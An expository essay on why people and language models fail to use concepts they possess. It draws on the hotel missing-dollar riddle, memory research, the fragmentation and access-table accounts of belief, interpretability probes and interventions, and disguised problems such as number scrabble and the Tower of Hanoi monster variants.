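# Knowing a concept and using it: how people and language models select a representation for a problem

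## The gap between having a concept and using it

People sometimes fail to solve a problem even though they know every concept the solution requires, because it does not occur to them to use the right one. Educators have complained about this for more than a century, psychologists have measured it, and researchers now look for something similar in language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Success depends heavily on the solver's representation of the problem, meaning the objects, relations and operations the solver works with. For instance, a problem about money can be represented as a series of sums or as a set of accounts with entries, and it may be very hard in one form but very easy in the other.

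One example is a riddle that has circulated since at least the 1930s. Three guests pay 10 dollars each for a 30-dollar hotel room. The manager notices that the room costs only 25 dollars and sends the porter to return five one-dollar bills. The porter can't split five bills evenly among three guests, so he gives each guest one and keeps two. Each guest has now paid 9 dollars, which makes 27. The porter has 2, which makes 29. Where is the other dollar?

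No dollar is missing. A ledger with one column for what the guests paid and one for who received it makes the mistake easy to see:

| Paid by the guests, after the refund | Received |
|---|---|
| First guest: 9 | Hotel: 25 |
| Second guest: 9 | Porter: 2 |
| Third guest: 9 | |
| **Total: 27** | **Total: 27** |

The porter's 2 dollars are in the right-hand column and are already part of the 27. Adding them to the left-hand total counts them twice, and the resulting 29 doesn't correspond to any actual amount of money. The original 30 is the 27 plus the 3 dollars the guests got back.

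With other numbers, the same addition fools hardly anyone. If the room costs 10 dollars, the porter carries up 20, gives each guest 6 and keeps 2. The guests have paid 12, 12 and 2 make 14, and few people would look for the missing 16. If the room costs 24 and the porter returns 3 dollars of the 6 and keeps 3, then 27 and 3 make 30 and there is no riddle, although the sum is just as meaningless. If *n* guests each get *g* dollars back out of a refund of *r*, the bad sum falls short of the original payment by 2*ng* − *r*, which is 1 in the usual version, 16 with the large refund and 0 in the last case. So a total that looks right is weak evidence that the solver represented the problem correctly.

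### Possession, selection and execution

Nearly everyone who is fooled by the riddle already knew what a ledger is. They could have explained one, picked one out from a pile of documents, and drawn one up for the hotel if told to. Having a concept means, roughly, being able to define it, recognise clear cases of it, or apply it on instruction. A person can pass one of these tests and fail another, as when a student recites a definition but cannot do anything with it, so it matters which tests a researcher used.

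The puzzled reader fails to treat the story as a ledger problem. Selection means settling on a representation for a problem, and it need not be deliberate. Most readers of the riddle select a running sum because the wording supplies it, presumably without ever comparing it with a ledger's two columns.

A reader may also select the ledger but fail in execution, by writing the porter's 2 dollars in the left-hand column or adding 25 and 2 wrongly.

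A child who has never learned about accounts, an adult who follows the story's addition and a careless bookkeeper may all say that a dollar has vanished. Suggesting that they draw up accounts might distinguish them, since the hint would help the adult but not the bookkeeper, and the child would not understand it. It is therefore useful to compare spontaneous use of a concept, with no hint that it is relevant, with cued use, after such a hint. Psychologists have made this comparison many times with pairs of analogous problems. Access can also vary with what a person needs the information for, which some philosophers record in "access tables".

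### Inert knowledge, inaccessible memories and hidden competence

Whitehead (1929) warned against "inert ideas", those "merely received into the mind without being utilised", in *The Aims of Education*, an address he first gave to English mathematics teachers in 1916. His example was a disciplined class that learns to solve quadratic equations from a textbook but may never connect them with anything else. "Inert knowledge" is now the usual term for knowledge that a person can state but does not use on problems where it would help. Whitehead blamed the teaching of disconnected subjects, but offered no measurements. The ledger doesn't fit that explanation well, because people who use accounts every week can presumably still fall for the riddle.

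Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, distinguished what is available in memory, meaning that it is still stored, from what is accessible, meaning that the person can retrieve it with the cues at hand. Koriat (2000) gives the everyday example of an acquaintance's name that we can't recall now but remember later, or recognise at once in a list. In the 1966 experiment, 929 high-school students around Toronto heard lists of words grouped under category names, such as "weapons" followed by "bomb" and "cannon". Half of them then wrote down the words they remembered without any cues, and half did so with the category names in front of them. On a list of 48 words from 48 categories, the names raised recall by 19.8 words, or 126%. Both halves had heard the same list in the same way, so many of the words that the uncued students missed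 must still have been in memory. When those students received the category names on a second test, they recalled more words on every list but one.

The parallel with the riddle is limited, because the students knew they were searching their memories and what they were looking for. A reader of the riddle has no idea that accounting concepts are worth searching for.

In linguistics, Noam Chomsky's *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965) drew a similar distinction between competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, and performance, the use of that knowledge in real situations, where distraction and limited memory interfere. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives the example of a native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" despite knowing how to conjugate the verb. It also describes a case where removing an obstacle to performance did not reveal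 hidden knowledge. Researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee, Nim, to get around the limits of a chimpanzee's vocal tract, but Nim still did not acquire the syntax. So we can't tell from a failure of performance alone whether the competence is there. The distinction is also too coarse for this report, because failing to think of the ledger and adding up its columns wrongly both count as competence with poor performance.

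### Separating selection from execution in the numbers

A little arithmetic helps here. Let *s* be the chance that a solver selects the right representation, *e* the success rate once the solver has selected it, and *b* the success rate without it, by guessing or by some other route. Then

P(correct) = *s*·*e* + (1 − *s*)·*b*

With invented values of *s* = 0.40, *e* = 0.85 and *b* = 0.10, the solvers who select well contribute 0.34 to the overall success rate and the others contribute 0.06, for a total of 40% correct. An experimenter who sees only that total might conclude that most of the solvers lack the concept or cannot handle it.

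A hint supplies a second equation. Suppose that it makes selection certain and gives nothing else away. Then *s* becomes 1 in the hinted group, so the hinted success rate is simply *e*. Put that rate in place of *e* in the formula, subtract *b* from both sides, and the result is

*s* = (unhinted rate − *b*) / (hinted rate − *b*)

With the invented values this is (0.40 − 0.10) / (0.85 − 0.10) = 0.40, as it should be. The main obstacle was selection.

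The formula helps interpret experiments, but it is not a theory of how anyone thinks. Its assumptions often fail, and it helps to know whether each failure raises or lowers the estimate.

Hints tend to reveal more than which concept to use. "Put the porter's tip under the hotel's money" suggests the bookkeeping and also does part of it. If the true success rate among selectors were 70% and the hint raised it to 85%, the unhinted rate would be 34% and the formula would return 0.32 instead of 0.40, because it would count some failures of execution as failures of selection.

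A hint also cannot make people select a concept they do not have. Suppose that only 80% of the solvers know what a ledger is. The hinted rate then drops to 70%, and the formula gives 0.50. This is the share of selectors among solvers who have the concept, which differs from the share among all solvers. To know which share the formula gives, researchers must test separately whether solvers have the concept.

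The formula also assumes that *e* is the same for people who select the representation unprompted and for people who needed the hint. This seems doubtful, because someone who thinks of a ledger unprompted is probably better than average at keeping one. If so, the estimate of *s* is too high.

The quantity *b* is usually the hardest to estimate. For an open question with an unusual answer, it may be close to zero. On a multiple-choice test with four options, blind guessing gives 25%, and a tempting wrong option can push the rate below that. Some problems can also be solved with more than one representation. A person can solve the hotel riddle by imagining a much larger refund, without using a ledger. As *b* approaches the hinted rate, the denominator approaches zero and the estimate becomes useless, though in that case the "right" representation was not helping much.

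Tulving and Pearlstone set a precedent for splitting a score in this way. They treated the number of words a student recalled as the number of categories from which the student recalled at least one word, times the number of words recalled per such category. Giving students the category names raised the number of categories but not the number of words per category, which averaged 2.32 with and without cues on the lists that had more than one word per category. Tulving and Pearlstone also checked whether the cues were just letting students guess. On one 24-word list, the cued students wrote down 3.1 more words than the others. Word-association norms suggested that guessing would add about 0.16 correct words, but the actual gain was 1.7. A similar check would make many hint experiments easier to interpret.

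### What a language model computes

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and computes probabilities for what comes next. It works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) uses this to explain why some models miscount the letter r in "strawberry". The word may enter a model as "str", "aw" and "berry", so the model has no direct access to the individual letters. The failure is more a problem of perception than of reasoning, so it is little evidence of how models select a representation.

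The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes the numbers, mixing in information from other tokens in the text. These numbers are the model's activations. They differ from text to text, while the weights, the numbers that govern the computation, stay fixed after training. The model uses the last layer's activations to compute a probability for every possible next token. A program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

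A base model is trained only to predict text. Developers turn it into a reasoning model by training it further, typically on worked examples and then by rewarding correct answers to problems with checkable solutions, so that it writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. This adds computation, because the model runs once for each token it writes, and each new token becomes input to the next run. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, cite theoretical results that a model of the standard type cannot solve many step-by-step problems in a single run. A model may therefore fail when it has to answer at once but succeed when it can write first. This complicates the study of selection, because the extra writing gives the model room both to find a better representation and to execute it, and a higher score does not show which of the two improved.

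The way researchers pose a question also affects how well a model does. To test grammar, they can ask the model whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is better English, or they can compare the probabilities it assigns to the two sentences, which is less demanding for the model. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, found that more demanding methods give lower scores on grammar and several other tasks, and that the difference is largest for models with fewer parameters and less training data. A poor answer from such a model may reflect trouble with the format of the test.

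Something closer to a selection failure can happen inside a network. Millière and Rathkopf describe small networks trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. Such a network can already contain a general method for the task while answers memorised earlier in training still interfere with its output. Its scores on new sums stay low until further training removes the memorised answers, so nobody could tell from the scores alone that it already had the general method.

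### Reading activations and changing them

Researchers often look inside a network with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read one piece of information from the activations. Sometimes it is just a weighted sum with a cut-off. To build a probe for bookkeeping problems, they would run a model on many problems, some suited to a ledger and some not, record the activations at one layer, and train the probe to tell the two groups apart. If the probe also sorts new problems correctly, the activations at that layer contain something that distinguishes the groups.

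A probe can read information from a model's internal values even if the model doesn't use that information. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) includes a toy network that takes three numbers, *i*, *j* and *k*, and computes three internal values, *i* + *j*, *i* + *j* + *k*, and *k*. The output is the second value; the other two have a weight of zero. For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, the internal values are 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe on the first value reads *i* + *j* without error, but overwriting the 5 with 50 leaves the output at 9, while overwriting the 9 with 50 changes the output to 50.

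Early research largely assumed that models use the information probes find, as Belinkov (2021) pointed out in the review *Probing Classifiers*. A probe can also succeed by detecting something other than the intended property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a part-of-speech probe that actually relies on word frequency. A probe may also just memorise which label goes with each word. To check for this, researchers train the same kind of probe on labels assigned to words at random, which *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes as a control task. If the probe does nearly as well on random labels, its accuracy comes mostly from its own training rather than from the model's representations.

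Overwriting the 5 and the 9 was a small example of an intervention, which is a deliberate change to a network's activations to see whether the output changes. In larger networks, researchers remove the direction that a probe relies on, or replace activations with those from another input. Probes and interventions can disagree in these networks too. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied a vision model that counts objects in pictures. At the middle layers, replacing activations in the parts of the network that correspond to the objects changed the answer, although probes found little information about the count there. At the last layer, probes could read the count from those parts, but replacing their activations no longer affected the answer. A failed probe therefore doesn't prove that a part of the network has no effect on the output, and a successful intervention doesn't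 by itself show what information the altered activations carried.

Suppose a probe decodes "bookkeeping problem" from a model's activations while the model's chain of thought adds 27 and 2. The probe may have picked up on words such as "paid" and "bill". Or the activations may encode the distinction without it influencing the method the model uses. An experimenter could strengthen whatever the probe detects and see whether the model starts to write out accounts. If it does, and a random change of the same size does not have the same effect, that is some evidence that the information affects which method the model selects.

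## Philosophical accounts of information that is held but out of reach

Many people get stuck when asked whether any English word ends in the letters "mt", although they know the word "dreamt" and can spell it. If someone had told them beforehand that "dreamt" ends in "mt", they might have replied that they already knew that. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, ask why the puzzle isn't trivial for a person who already has enough information to solve it.

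Information that a person holds but can't reach is awkward for philosophers, because their standard models describe a mind by a single body of information. In one widely used model, a person's beliefs are a set of possible worlds, or complete ways things could be, and the person believes whatever is true in all of them. Either "dreamt" is an English word in all of the stuck solver's worlds or it isn't. If it is, the model wrongly predicts that the solver will answer at once, and if it isn't, the model wrongly predicts that the solver will hesitate when asked whether "dreamt" is a word.

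The same model has another well-known defect, the problem of logical omniscience. If P is true in all of a person's worlds, then so is everything that follows from P, however long the proof. Mathematical truths hold in every possible world, so the model implies that everybody believes all of them. Egan argues in *Fragmented Models of Belief* that changing the model to allow for illogical people wouldn't solve the puzzle about "dreamt". Egan's example is Lucille, who can't recall the name of the youngest child in *The Sound of Music* but says "Yes, of course" when asked whether it was Gretl. Her degree of belief that it was Gretl must be low to explain why she can't recall the name and high to explain why she says yes. Letting her be inconsistent about other things doesn't help, because the problem comes from using one body of information to explain everything she does.

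### Fragmentation

In "Logic for Equivocators" (1982), David Lewis reported that he used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These can't all be true, but Lewis did not act as if he believed a contradiction. He suggested that his beliefs came in fragments, each of them consistent, and that "different fragments came into action in different situations". Robert Stalnaker's *Inquiry* (1984) similarly proposed that a person can be in two stable belief states at once, each of which guides behaviour in its own kind of situation. Egan borrows Seth Yalcin's image of a believer who steers by an atlas, choosing a page for the occasion, rather than by a single map.

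Fragmentation also covers cases without any contradiction. A friend of Egan's was watching a film during a thunderstorm when the power went out. The friend decided to check email instead and went upstairs to turn on the computer. People who do this feel foolish rather than informed when nothing happens, because they already knew that computers need electricity but didn't use that knowledge when deciding what to do.

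To predict what someone will do, we need to know which fragment of their information guides which behaviour, not just which fragments they have. Elga and Rayo imagine a witness who confidently picks thin, bearded men out of line-ups but, when working with a police artist, produces a sketch of a fat, beardless man. Another witness does the reverse. Both have the same two pictures of the culprit and differ only in when they use each one.

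### Access tables

Elga and Rayo use an "access table" to record what information a person can use immediately in different situations, such as answering a certain kind of question. They call these situations "elicitation conditions". Mathematically, the table is a function from conditions to bodies of information. They compare memory to an old printed phone book, which quickly gives the number for a name but is nearly useless for finding the name for a number. Hackers in the early 1980s prized "reverse phone books", which contained the same listings sorted by number.

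A small table for one person facing the word puzzle might look like this:

| Condition | Accessible before the insight | Accessible after the insight |
|---|---|---|
| "Is 'dreamt' a word?" | "Dreamt" is an English word, spelled D-R-E-A-M-T | The same |
| "Which word ends in MT?" | Nothing that helps | "Dreamt" is an English word, spelled D-R-E-A-M-T |

The insight changes one entry. The solver could already use the information to confirm that "dreamt" is a word, and can now also use it to find a word with a given ending. Some philosophers would say that the solver also learns something new. Elga and Rayo doubt this, though they don't argue the point there.

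The table does not specify how the information is stored, or whether it is stored in that form at all. Elga and Rayo borrow an analogy from Rohit Parikh, in which a customer who wants a book quickly doesn't care whether the seller has it in a warehouse or prints it on demand.

Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, make the entries more precise. Each row contains a probability function, which assigns a probability to every proposition and obeys the usual laws. Let D be the proposition that "dreamt" is an English word with that spelling. The probability of D is high when the solver has the word in mind and low when the solver is stuck. But a low probability for D means a high probability that D is false, and a stuck solver is not confident that "dreamt" isn't a word, as Bjerring and Tang (2023) point out in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*.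 Elga and Rayo therefore deny that a row is a belief. On their view, a person believes D if the table as a whole predicts enough of the behaviour we expect from someone who believes it. So the solver believes that "dreamt" is a word even while stuck.

Conditions can also differ in how a person has to respond. Elga and Rayo describe a patient with a disorder of visual recognition who could not report the angle of a slot, or turn a card to match it, but could post the card through the slot without error. Cycling is a more ordinary example. To turn right, a cyclist typically starts by steering left. Competent cyclists all do this, but most say the opposite when they explain how to ride. Elga and Rayo suggest that the difference between knowing how to do something and knowing facts about it might be that the same information is available for one sort of action but not for another.

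### Making decisions with part of what one knows

Under standard decision theory, people should normally maximise expected utility by choosing the option whose possible results are best on average, weighted by their probabilities. Elga and Rayo show that this can fail badly for ordinary reasoners. In their example, Professor Moriarty will set off a bomb unless Dr Watson solves a hard logic problem within seconds, but Moriarty has accidentally left a note with the answer nearby. It is clearly reasonable for Watson to look at the note. But the standard theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so it treats Watson as already certain of the answer and looking as wasted effort.

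Under their replacement, the Fragmented Choice Rule, people should maximise expected utility relative to the row for the condition they are in. For someone with only one row, this is the ordinary rule. Watson's current row does not contain the answer, so he should look.

The rule also applies to the decision whether to think. Moriarty offers Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if a complicated sentence about the weather is true. With S for "it is sunny" and W for "it is windy", the sentence is equivalent to

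((S and not W) or S) and not (W and S) and ((S and W) or W)

The part before the first main "and" is true exactly when S is true, the middle part exactly when S and W are not both true, and the last part exactly when W is true. The whole sentence is therefore a contradiction, but Watson doesn't see this at first. Suppose his current row gives the sentence a probability of 0.2 (an invented number). Buying the bet immediately is worth 0.2 × £100 − £5 = £15 on average. If he expects thinking to settle the matter, he can think first and buy only if the sentence is true, which is worth 0.2 × £95 = £19 on average. So he should think, as long as the effort costs him less than £4. As he attends to one part of the sentence after another, Elga and Rayo's model adds what he works out to every row of his table, until the sentence has a probability of zero and he turns the bet down.

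Egan (2021), in *Comments on Elga and Rayo, "Fragmentation and Logical Omniscience"*, raises an objection to the rule, one that matters a great deal for problem solving. Someone who has promised to collect the children from school, but forgets while working on a paper, may well be maximising expected utility given the information they are using at the time. Their mistake was to leave out the promise, but the rule cannot count that as a mistake. The person fooled by the hotel riddle is in the same position, because adding 27 and 2 may be reasonable relative to a row that doesn't include accounts.

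Egan doesn't conclude that people should use everything they know all the time. Because attention is limited, a driver in Baltimore does well to have beliefs about Baltimore available and beliefs about New Brunswick out of the way. Egan doesn't think it is obvious what principle separates well-targeted access from badly targeted access.

### Awareness and questions

Awareness logic is another attempt to explain why some information goes unused. The computer scientists Fagin and Halpern introduced it in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (1985) and published a fuller version in 1988. In this logic, people implicitly believe whatever is true in all the worlds they consider possible, but they explicitly believe only the part of it that they are aware of. The stuck solver implicitly believes that "dreamt" ends in "mt", but doesn't explicitly believe it while the word is out of mind.

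This describes the solver's situation well enough, but it does not explain why one question brings the word to mind when another doesn't. Awareness may also not be enough, since a bookkeeper could read the hotel riddle while fully aware of the ledger open on the desk and still not connect the two. Fagin and Halpern's paper also contains a separate logic closer to fragmentation, in which a reasoner is a "society of minds" with clusters of beliefs that may contradict one another.

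Yalcin (2018), in *Belief As Question-Sensitive*, says a belief has three parts: a person, a question and the person's answer to it. A question divides the possible worlds into groups, one for each possible answer. "Is 'dreamt' a word?" divides them into two groups. "Which word ends in MT?" divides them into many more, according to which words have that ending. A person can have an answer to the first question without having one to the second, even though the same fact about English settles both. Murillo Vargas (2025), in *SSPP 2025*, adds that a limited mind might work this way because a question reduces the information it has to process to the differences between the possible answers.

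Questions give a more principled way to divide up an access table than an open-ended list of conditions, but they don't seem to cover every case. The patient with the card could use the angle of the slot to post the card but not to report the angle, which is hard to see as a difference between two questions. Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal, in *The Role of Questions, Circumstances, and Algorithms in Belief*, also argue that the approach avoids some problems of logical omniscience but runs into similar ones. This could happen because the answer to a detailed enough question already contains many consequences that are hard to work out, and the person counts, on this model, as believing all of them. Kipper (2024), in *Idle Questions*, makes a similar objection to a later version by Daniel Hoek, in which beliefs form a web of questions and answers.

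### Does each fragment still know too much?

Elga and Rayo want a model of people who are competent at logic without being omniscient, and they show that a single set of probabilities can't provide one. A competent person shouldn't think that "it is sunny and windy" is more probable than "it is sunny". More generally, if A obviously implies B, then B should get at least as high a probability as A. But a long proof is a chain of obvious steps from A₁ to Aₙ, and someone who respects each step has

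P(A₁) ≤ P(A₂) ≤ … ≤ P(Aₙ)

and therefore respects the whole proof, however hard it is to find. Elga and Rayo avoid this by spreading the steps over different rows. In each condition, words such as "and" and "not" only have to behave properly for the sentences that the person is attending to.

Egan thinks this standard is still too demanding, knows no one who would meet it, and would prefer one that comes in degrees. Egan also thinks Watson need not update every row after each step, because the current row is enough to explain why he turns down the bet. Elga and Rayo themselves call this part a toy model and say a more general one would probably leave some rows unchanged.

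Bjerring and Tang's objection is harder to answer. A fragment is still a set of possible worlds, and whatever follows logically from truths in a possible world is also true in that world. Suppose that a fragment contains a few premises and a general rule, such as "whenever 'A' and 'if A, then B' are true, 'B' is true". Then, on this account, the person knows every conclusion that repeated use of the rule can produce from those premises, because each one is true in every world of the fragment. Two premises and the rules for "not" and "if" are enough to produce extremely complicated conclusions.

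A defender could keep the premises and the rule in separate fragments. This avoids omniscience, but a person might then know that Rome is hot, and that if Rome is hot it has many fountains, and be unable to conclude that it has many fountains, which is an inference that ordinarily competent people can make. A defender could also say that people know the rule but fail to recognise particular instances of it. Bjerring and Tang reply that people usually miss an instance because they haven't grasped the form of a sentence, and in this case they understand all the sentences involved.

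The remaining reply is that the later conclusions may not count because the person isn't attending to them. This is closest to what Elga and Rayo propose, and it blocks the argument if people know only how "and" works in the sentences in front of them. Bjerring and Tang find it strange that someone could attend to "S₂" and to "S₁ and S₂" but lose sight of "S₂ and (S₁ and S₂)", which has no new parts. It is also hard to deny that people know rules in general form, because first-year logic students learn them that way. So the objection seems to succeed against fragmentation as an account of deduction. It largely doesn't affect the word puzzle, where the solver has to find one item and deduce almost nothing.

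### Divided storage or limited processing

*Fragmentation and Representation Processing*, an article in *Manuscrito*, proposes to explain, without dividing beliefs into fragments, why people fail to use information they hold. It attributes these failures to how the mind processes representations, and argues that they can occur even if all of a person's beliefs belong to a single state.

The article starts with Stalnaker's example of a simple machine that takes in two whole numbers. Component A registers whether one number is odd or even, and component B does the same for the other. Given 1571 and 1591, the machine registers "odd" twice. This implies that the sum is even, but nothing in the machine can respond to that fact. If it also had a component C that compared the two results, it could give one output for even sums and another for odd ones. It would then have access to the information,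 in the sense that its behaviour could depend on whether the sum is even.

Another machine in the article tests whether one formula implies another by applying a rule repeatedly until it reaches the target or runs out of time. It may get from *s*₁ to *s*₂, and from *s*₂ to *s*₃, but run out of time on the way from *s*₁ to *s*₃. Bjerring and Tang found it very hard to use fragments to reproduce this pattern, in which each step is manageable but the whole proof is not. The machine can produce it without logically perfect fragments.

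The article also applies the argument to Lewis. One of his fragments was supposed to contain the beliefs that Nassau Street ran east–west and that the railway was parallel to it. A fragment includes everything that follows from it, so this one must also have contained the belief that the railway did not run north–south. But there may have been no situation in which Lewis would have said so or acted on it. A more natural explanation is that he never put the two beliefs together.

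The disagreement is smaller than it first appears, because the article defines access relative to a condition and a kind of behaviour, much as Elga and Rayo do. One could draw up an access table for the machine that runs out of time by dropping the requirement that each row contain a logically perfect body of information. Also, showing that invented machines can work without fragments doesn't show that people do. The article acknowledges that a full account would need an empirical description of human reasoning and a general principle connecting access with belief.

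In the 2026 blog post *Logical omniscience*, the philosopher Schwarz agrees that fragments are too crude. Suppose a weak chess player makes a move that allows checkmate in two. A friend points out a bishop move that leaves the player two possible replies, both of which lose. None of this is news to the player, who knew how all the pieces move, so the problem is access rather than ignorance. Schwarz therefore sees little use in models where the player believes in an impossible situation in which the move was safe, since it is hard to say what that situation would be like.

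Fragmentation does better, because on this account the player hasn't put the information together. But people can typically combine two or three relevant facts and fail only when they need seven or eight, and Schwarz knows of no fragmentation model that explains this. A limit on processing explains it more naturally, since each extra fact adds work. Schwarz also points out that a mind stores information in various formats and may need it in another. Converting it may be too hard, or the mind may have no good index for finding it. The phone book is a case of poor indexing, and "dreamt" may be another, if people find words in memory mainly by meaning or by their first sounds.

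### Explaining a failure or recording it

Elga and Rayo say that access tables explain behaviour by showing that particular cases belong to a pattern. Whether a table does this depends on the choice of conditions. A row for "asked for a word ending in MT" only records that the solver got stuck. A row for "asked for a word, given its last letters" implies that the solver will also have trouble with other endings, which could be false. Elga and Rayo want conditions fine enough to capture as much of a person's rational behaviour as possible, but coarse enough to give a reasonably systematic description. Egan worries that without firmer constraints, some way of matching information to situations will always fit whatever a person does.

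Elga and Rayo decline to tie the rows to how a person's mind stores and retrieves information, because they want to be able to say that two creatures with completely different brains have access to the same information. Their tables allow this, but as a result a table can't give the cause of a failure. The same two rows describe a solver who was searching sensibly but ran out of time and a solver who has no way to recall a word from its ending. An extra minute would probably help the first solver. The second might need a different cue, such as a suggestion to think of past tenses, but nothing in the table gives a reason to try it.

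## How the form of a problem changes its difficulty

In number scrabble, two players take turns picking digits from 1 to 9, and each digit can be picked only once. The first player to hold three digits that add up to 15 wins. Suppose your opponent has 2 and 8, you have 5, and it is your turn. Picking 4 loses the game, but this is far from obvious.

It becomes much easier to see if you lay the digits out in a magic square, where every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15:

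| 4 | 9 | 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **3** | **5** | **7** |
| **8** | **1** | **6** |

Eight sets of three different digits from 1 to 9 add up to 15, and they are the eight lines of the square. Number scrabble is therefore the same game as noughts and crosses. Your opponent has 2 and 8, which are opposite corners, and you have 5, the centre. If you take the corner 4, you threaten to complete 4, 5 and 6, so your opponent takes the corner 6. That creates two threats, 2 + 6 + 7 and 8 + 6 + 1, and you can block only one. If you take a side such as 7, your opponent has to block you at 3, and correct play then leads to a draw.

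Psychologists call two problems isomorphs if every position and legal move in one corresponds to a position and legal move in the other. Number scrabble is an isomorph of noughts and crosses, so anyone who is good at noughts and crosses already knows how to play it well once they find the magic square that connects the two games. Because finding the square takes some work, the game is an imperfect example of a failure to select a better representation.

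*The Interaction between Perceptual and Cognitive Processes in a Distributed Problem Solving Task* (Zhang, 1993) measured how much the layout matters. Eighty students played against a computer, 20 with digits, 20 with circles joined by lines, and the rest with versions based on shapes or colours. The computer always opened with an even digit, or a corner in the version with lines, and never lost. To force a draw, a student had to reply with 5, then pick an odd digit, and then keep blocking. Students played until they had drawn ten games in a row or played 50 in total. Significantly more students succeeded with the lines than with the digits, which were as hard as the shapes.

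Zhang had predicted that people given digits would tend to pick large numbers, which seem to reach 15 faster. Students given digits did open with 5 less often than those given lines, though other habits could also explain this. The lines could mislead players too. The centre lies on four lines, a corner on three and a side on two, so a player who prefers circles on more lines gets the first move right but the second wrong.

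*Isomorphic Representations Lead to the Discovery of Different Forms of a Common Strategy* found that people with a better representation of noughts and crosses learned faster and discovered more general versions of the winning strategy.

### The mutilated chessboard

A chessboard has 64 squares, and 32 dominoes can cover it if each covers two neighbouring squares. If you cut off two diagonally opposite corners, can 31 dominoes cover the remaining 62 squares?

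Trial and error is a poor way to find out whether 31 dominoes can cover a chessboard with two opposite corners removed. There are 12,988,816 ways to cover a complete board, and one failed attempt on the reduced board doesn't rule out other arrangements. But opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Each domino covers one square of each colour, so 31 dominoes would need 31 squares of each, which makes the covering impossible.

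The argument replaces the board with two numbers, the counts of uncovered squares of each colour. They start at (32, 30), and each domino subtracts one from both. After 30 dominoes they are at (2, 0), which leaves two squares of the same colour, and no domino can cover both. The colours make a useful fact easy to see, but they add no information, because anyone can call a square dark when its row and column numbers add up to an even number. The argument is also much easier to follow than to think of.

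If the two missing squares have different colours, a covering always exists. A closed path can visit every square once, always stepping to a neighbouring square. The colours alternate along it, so removing one dark and one light square leaves only stretches with an even number of squares, which dominoes can fill from end to end. With four missing squares, equal numbers of dark and light squares no longer guarantee a covering. For example, removing both neighbours of one corner and two other squares of the corner's colour leaves 30 squares of each colour, but no domino can cover the corner.

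So a representation determines which states a solver can tell apart. An enormous number of half-covered boards have the same two counts, which makes the proof short, but the counts don't show the stranded corner. A representation also affects which moves a solver considers. Taking the centre is a natural idea on a square grid, but the equivalent move, taking 5, doesn't stand out in a list of digits.

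Some facts are visible in one representation but have to be worked out in another. On the grid, a threat is two marks in a line with a gap. With digits, a player has to add up each pair the opponent holds, subtract the sum from 15 and check whether the result is still available. An opponent with three digits has three pairs to check, and the player has to remember the results while planning a move.

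### The Tower of Hanoi in disguise

Herbert Simon and John Hayes studied these effects in the 1970s, including in *The Understanding Process* (1976), with disguised versions of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. In the usual puzzle, three disks of different sizes sit on three pegs. The solver must get from one arrangement to another by moving one disk at a time from the top of a stack, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Each disk can be on any of the three pegs, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 arrangements.

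In the disguised versions, three monsters of different sizes hold three globes of different sizes, and the goal is for each monster to end up with a globe that matches its size. *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty* (Kotovsky and Kushmerick, 1991) gives the rules of two versions. In the "monster move" problem, the monsters pass globes to one another. A monster with two globes can pass on only the larger one, and can't pass it to a monster who has a larger globe. In the "monster change" problem, the globes stay where they are but change size. If two globes are the same size, only the one held by the larger monster can change, and no globe can change to the size of a globe held by a larger monster.

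The two stories correspond to the original puzzle as follows:

| Tower of Hanoi | Monster move | Monster change |
|---|---|---|
| A disk | A globe | A monster |
| The peg the disk is on | The monster holding the globe | The size of the monster's globe |
| Moving a disk | Passing a globe | Changing a globe's size |
| The smallest disk | The largest globe | The largest monster |

People took about twice as long on change problems as on move problems. Both have the same number of arrangements, the same connections between them and the same shortest solution length, so none of these can explain the difference. *Why Are Some Problems Hard?* (Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon, 1985) reports even larger gaps across more versions. The hardest took 29.39 minutes, about 16 times as long as the 1.83 minutes for the ordinary puzzle with disks and pegs.

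Changing a puzzle's story doesn't always change its difficulty. In another puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river under certain restrictions. Greeno (1974) and Jeffries and colleagues (1977) replaced them with other characters, such as elves and men, and found no measurable effect on solution times or on the moves people made. This is presumably because solvers still had the same things to picture and check.

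The monster stories change what a solver has to picture. In one experiment, people saw single moves very briefly and judged whether they were legal. In the move problem, they were fairly quick to compare two globes held by the same monster, and slower when different monsters held them. Change problems were harder still, because people had to imagine a globe at its new size before they could compare it with another.

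These differences alone were too small to explain the gap in solution times. Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon found the rest of the explanation in how people worked through the problems. At first, people moved slowly, broke rules, and ended up as far from the goal as when they started. Then they reached the solution quickly, in roughly the last minute. This final phase was about equally fast in every version, while the slow phase lasted longer in the harder ones.

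During the dash, people typically paused, made two quick moves, paused again and made the last three. The pauses suggest that they had begun to plan two moves at a time. For example, if the medium monster is holding the large globe and needs the medium one, the solver has to get rid of the large globe before giving it the medium one. According to Kotovsky and his colleagues, solvers couldn't plan like this earlier because remembering and checking the rules took up too much of their working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once. Practice made the rules easier to use and left room for planning.

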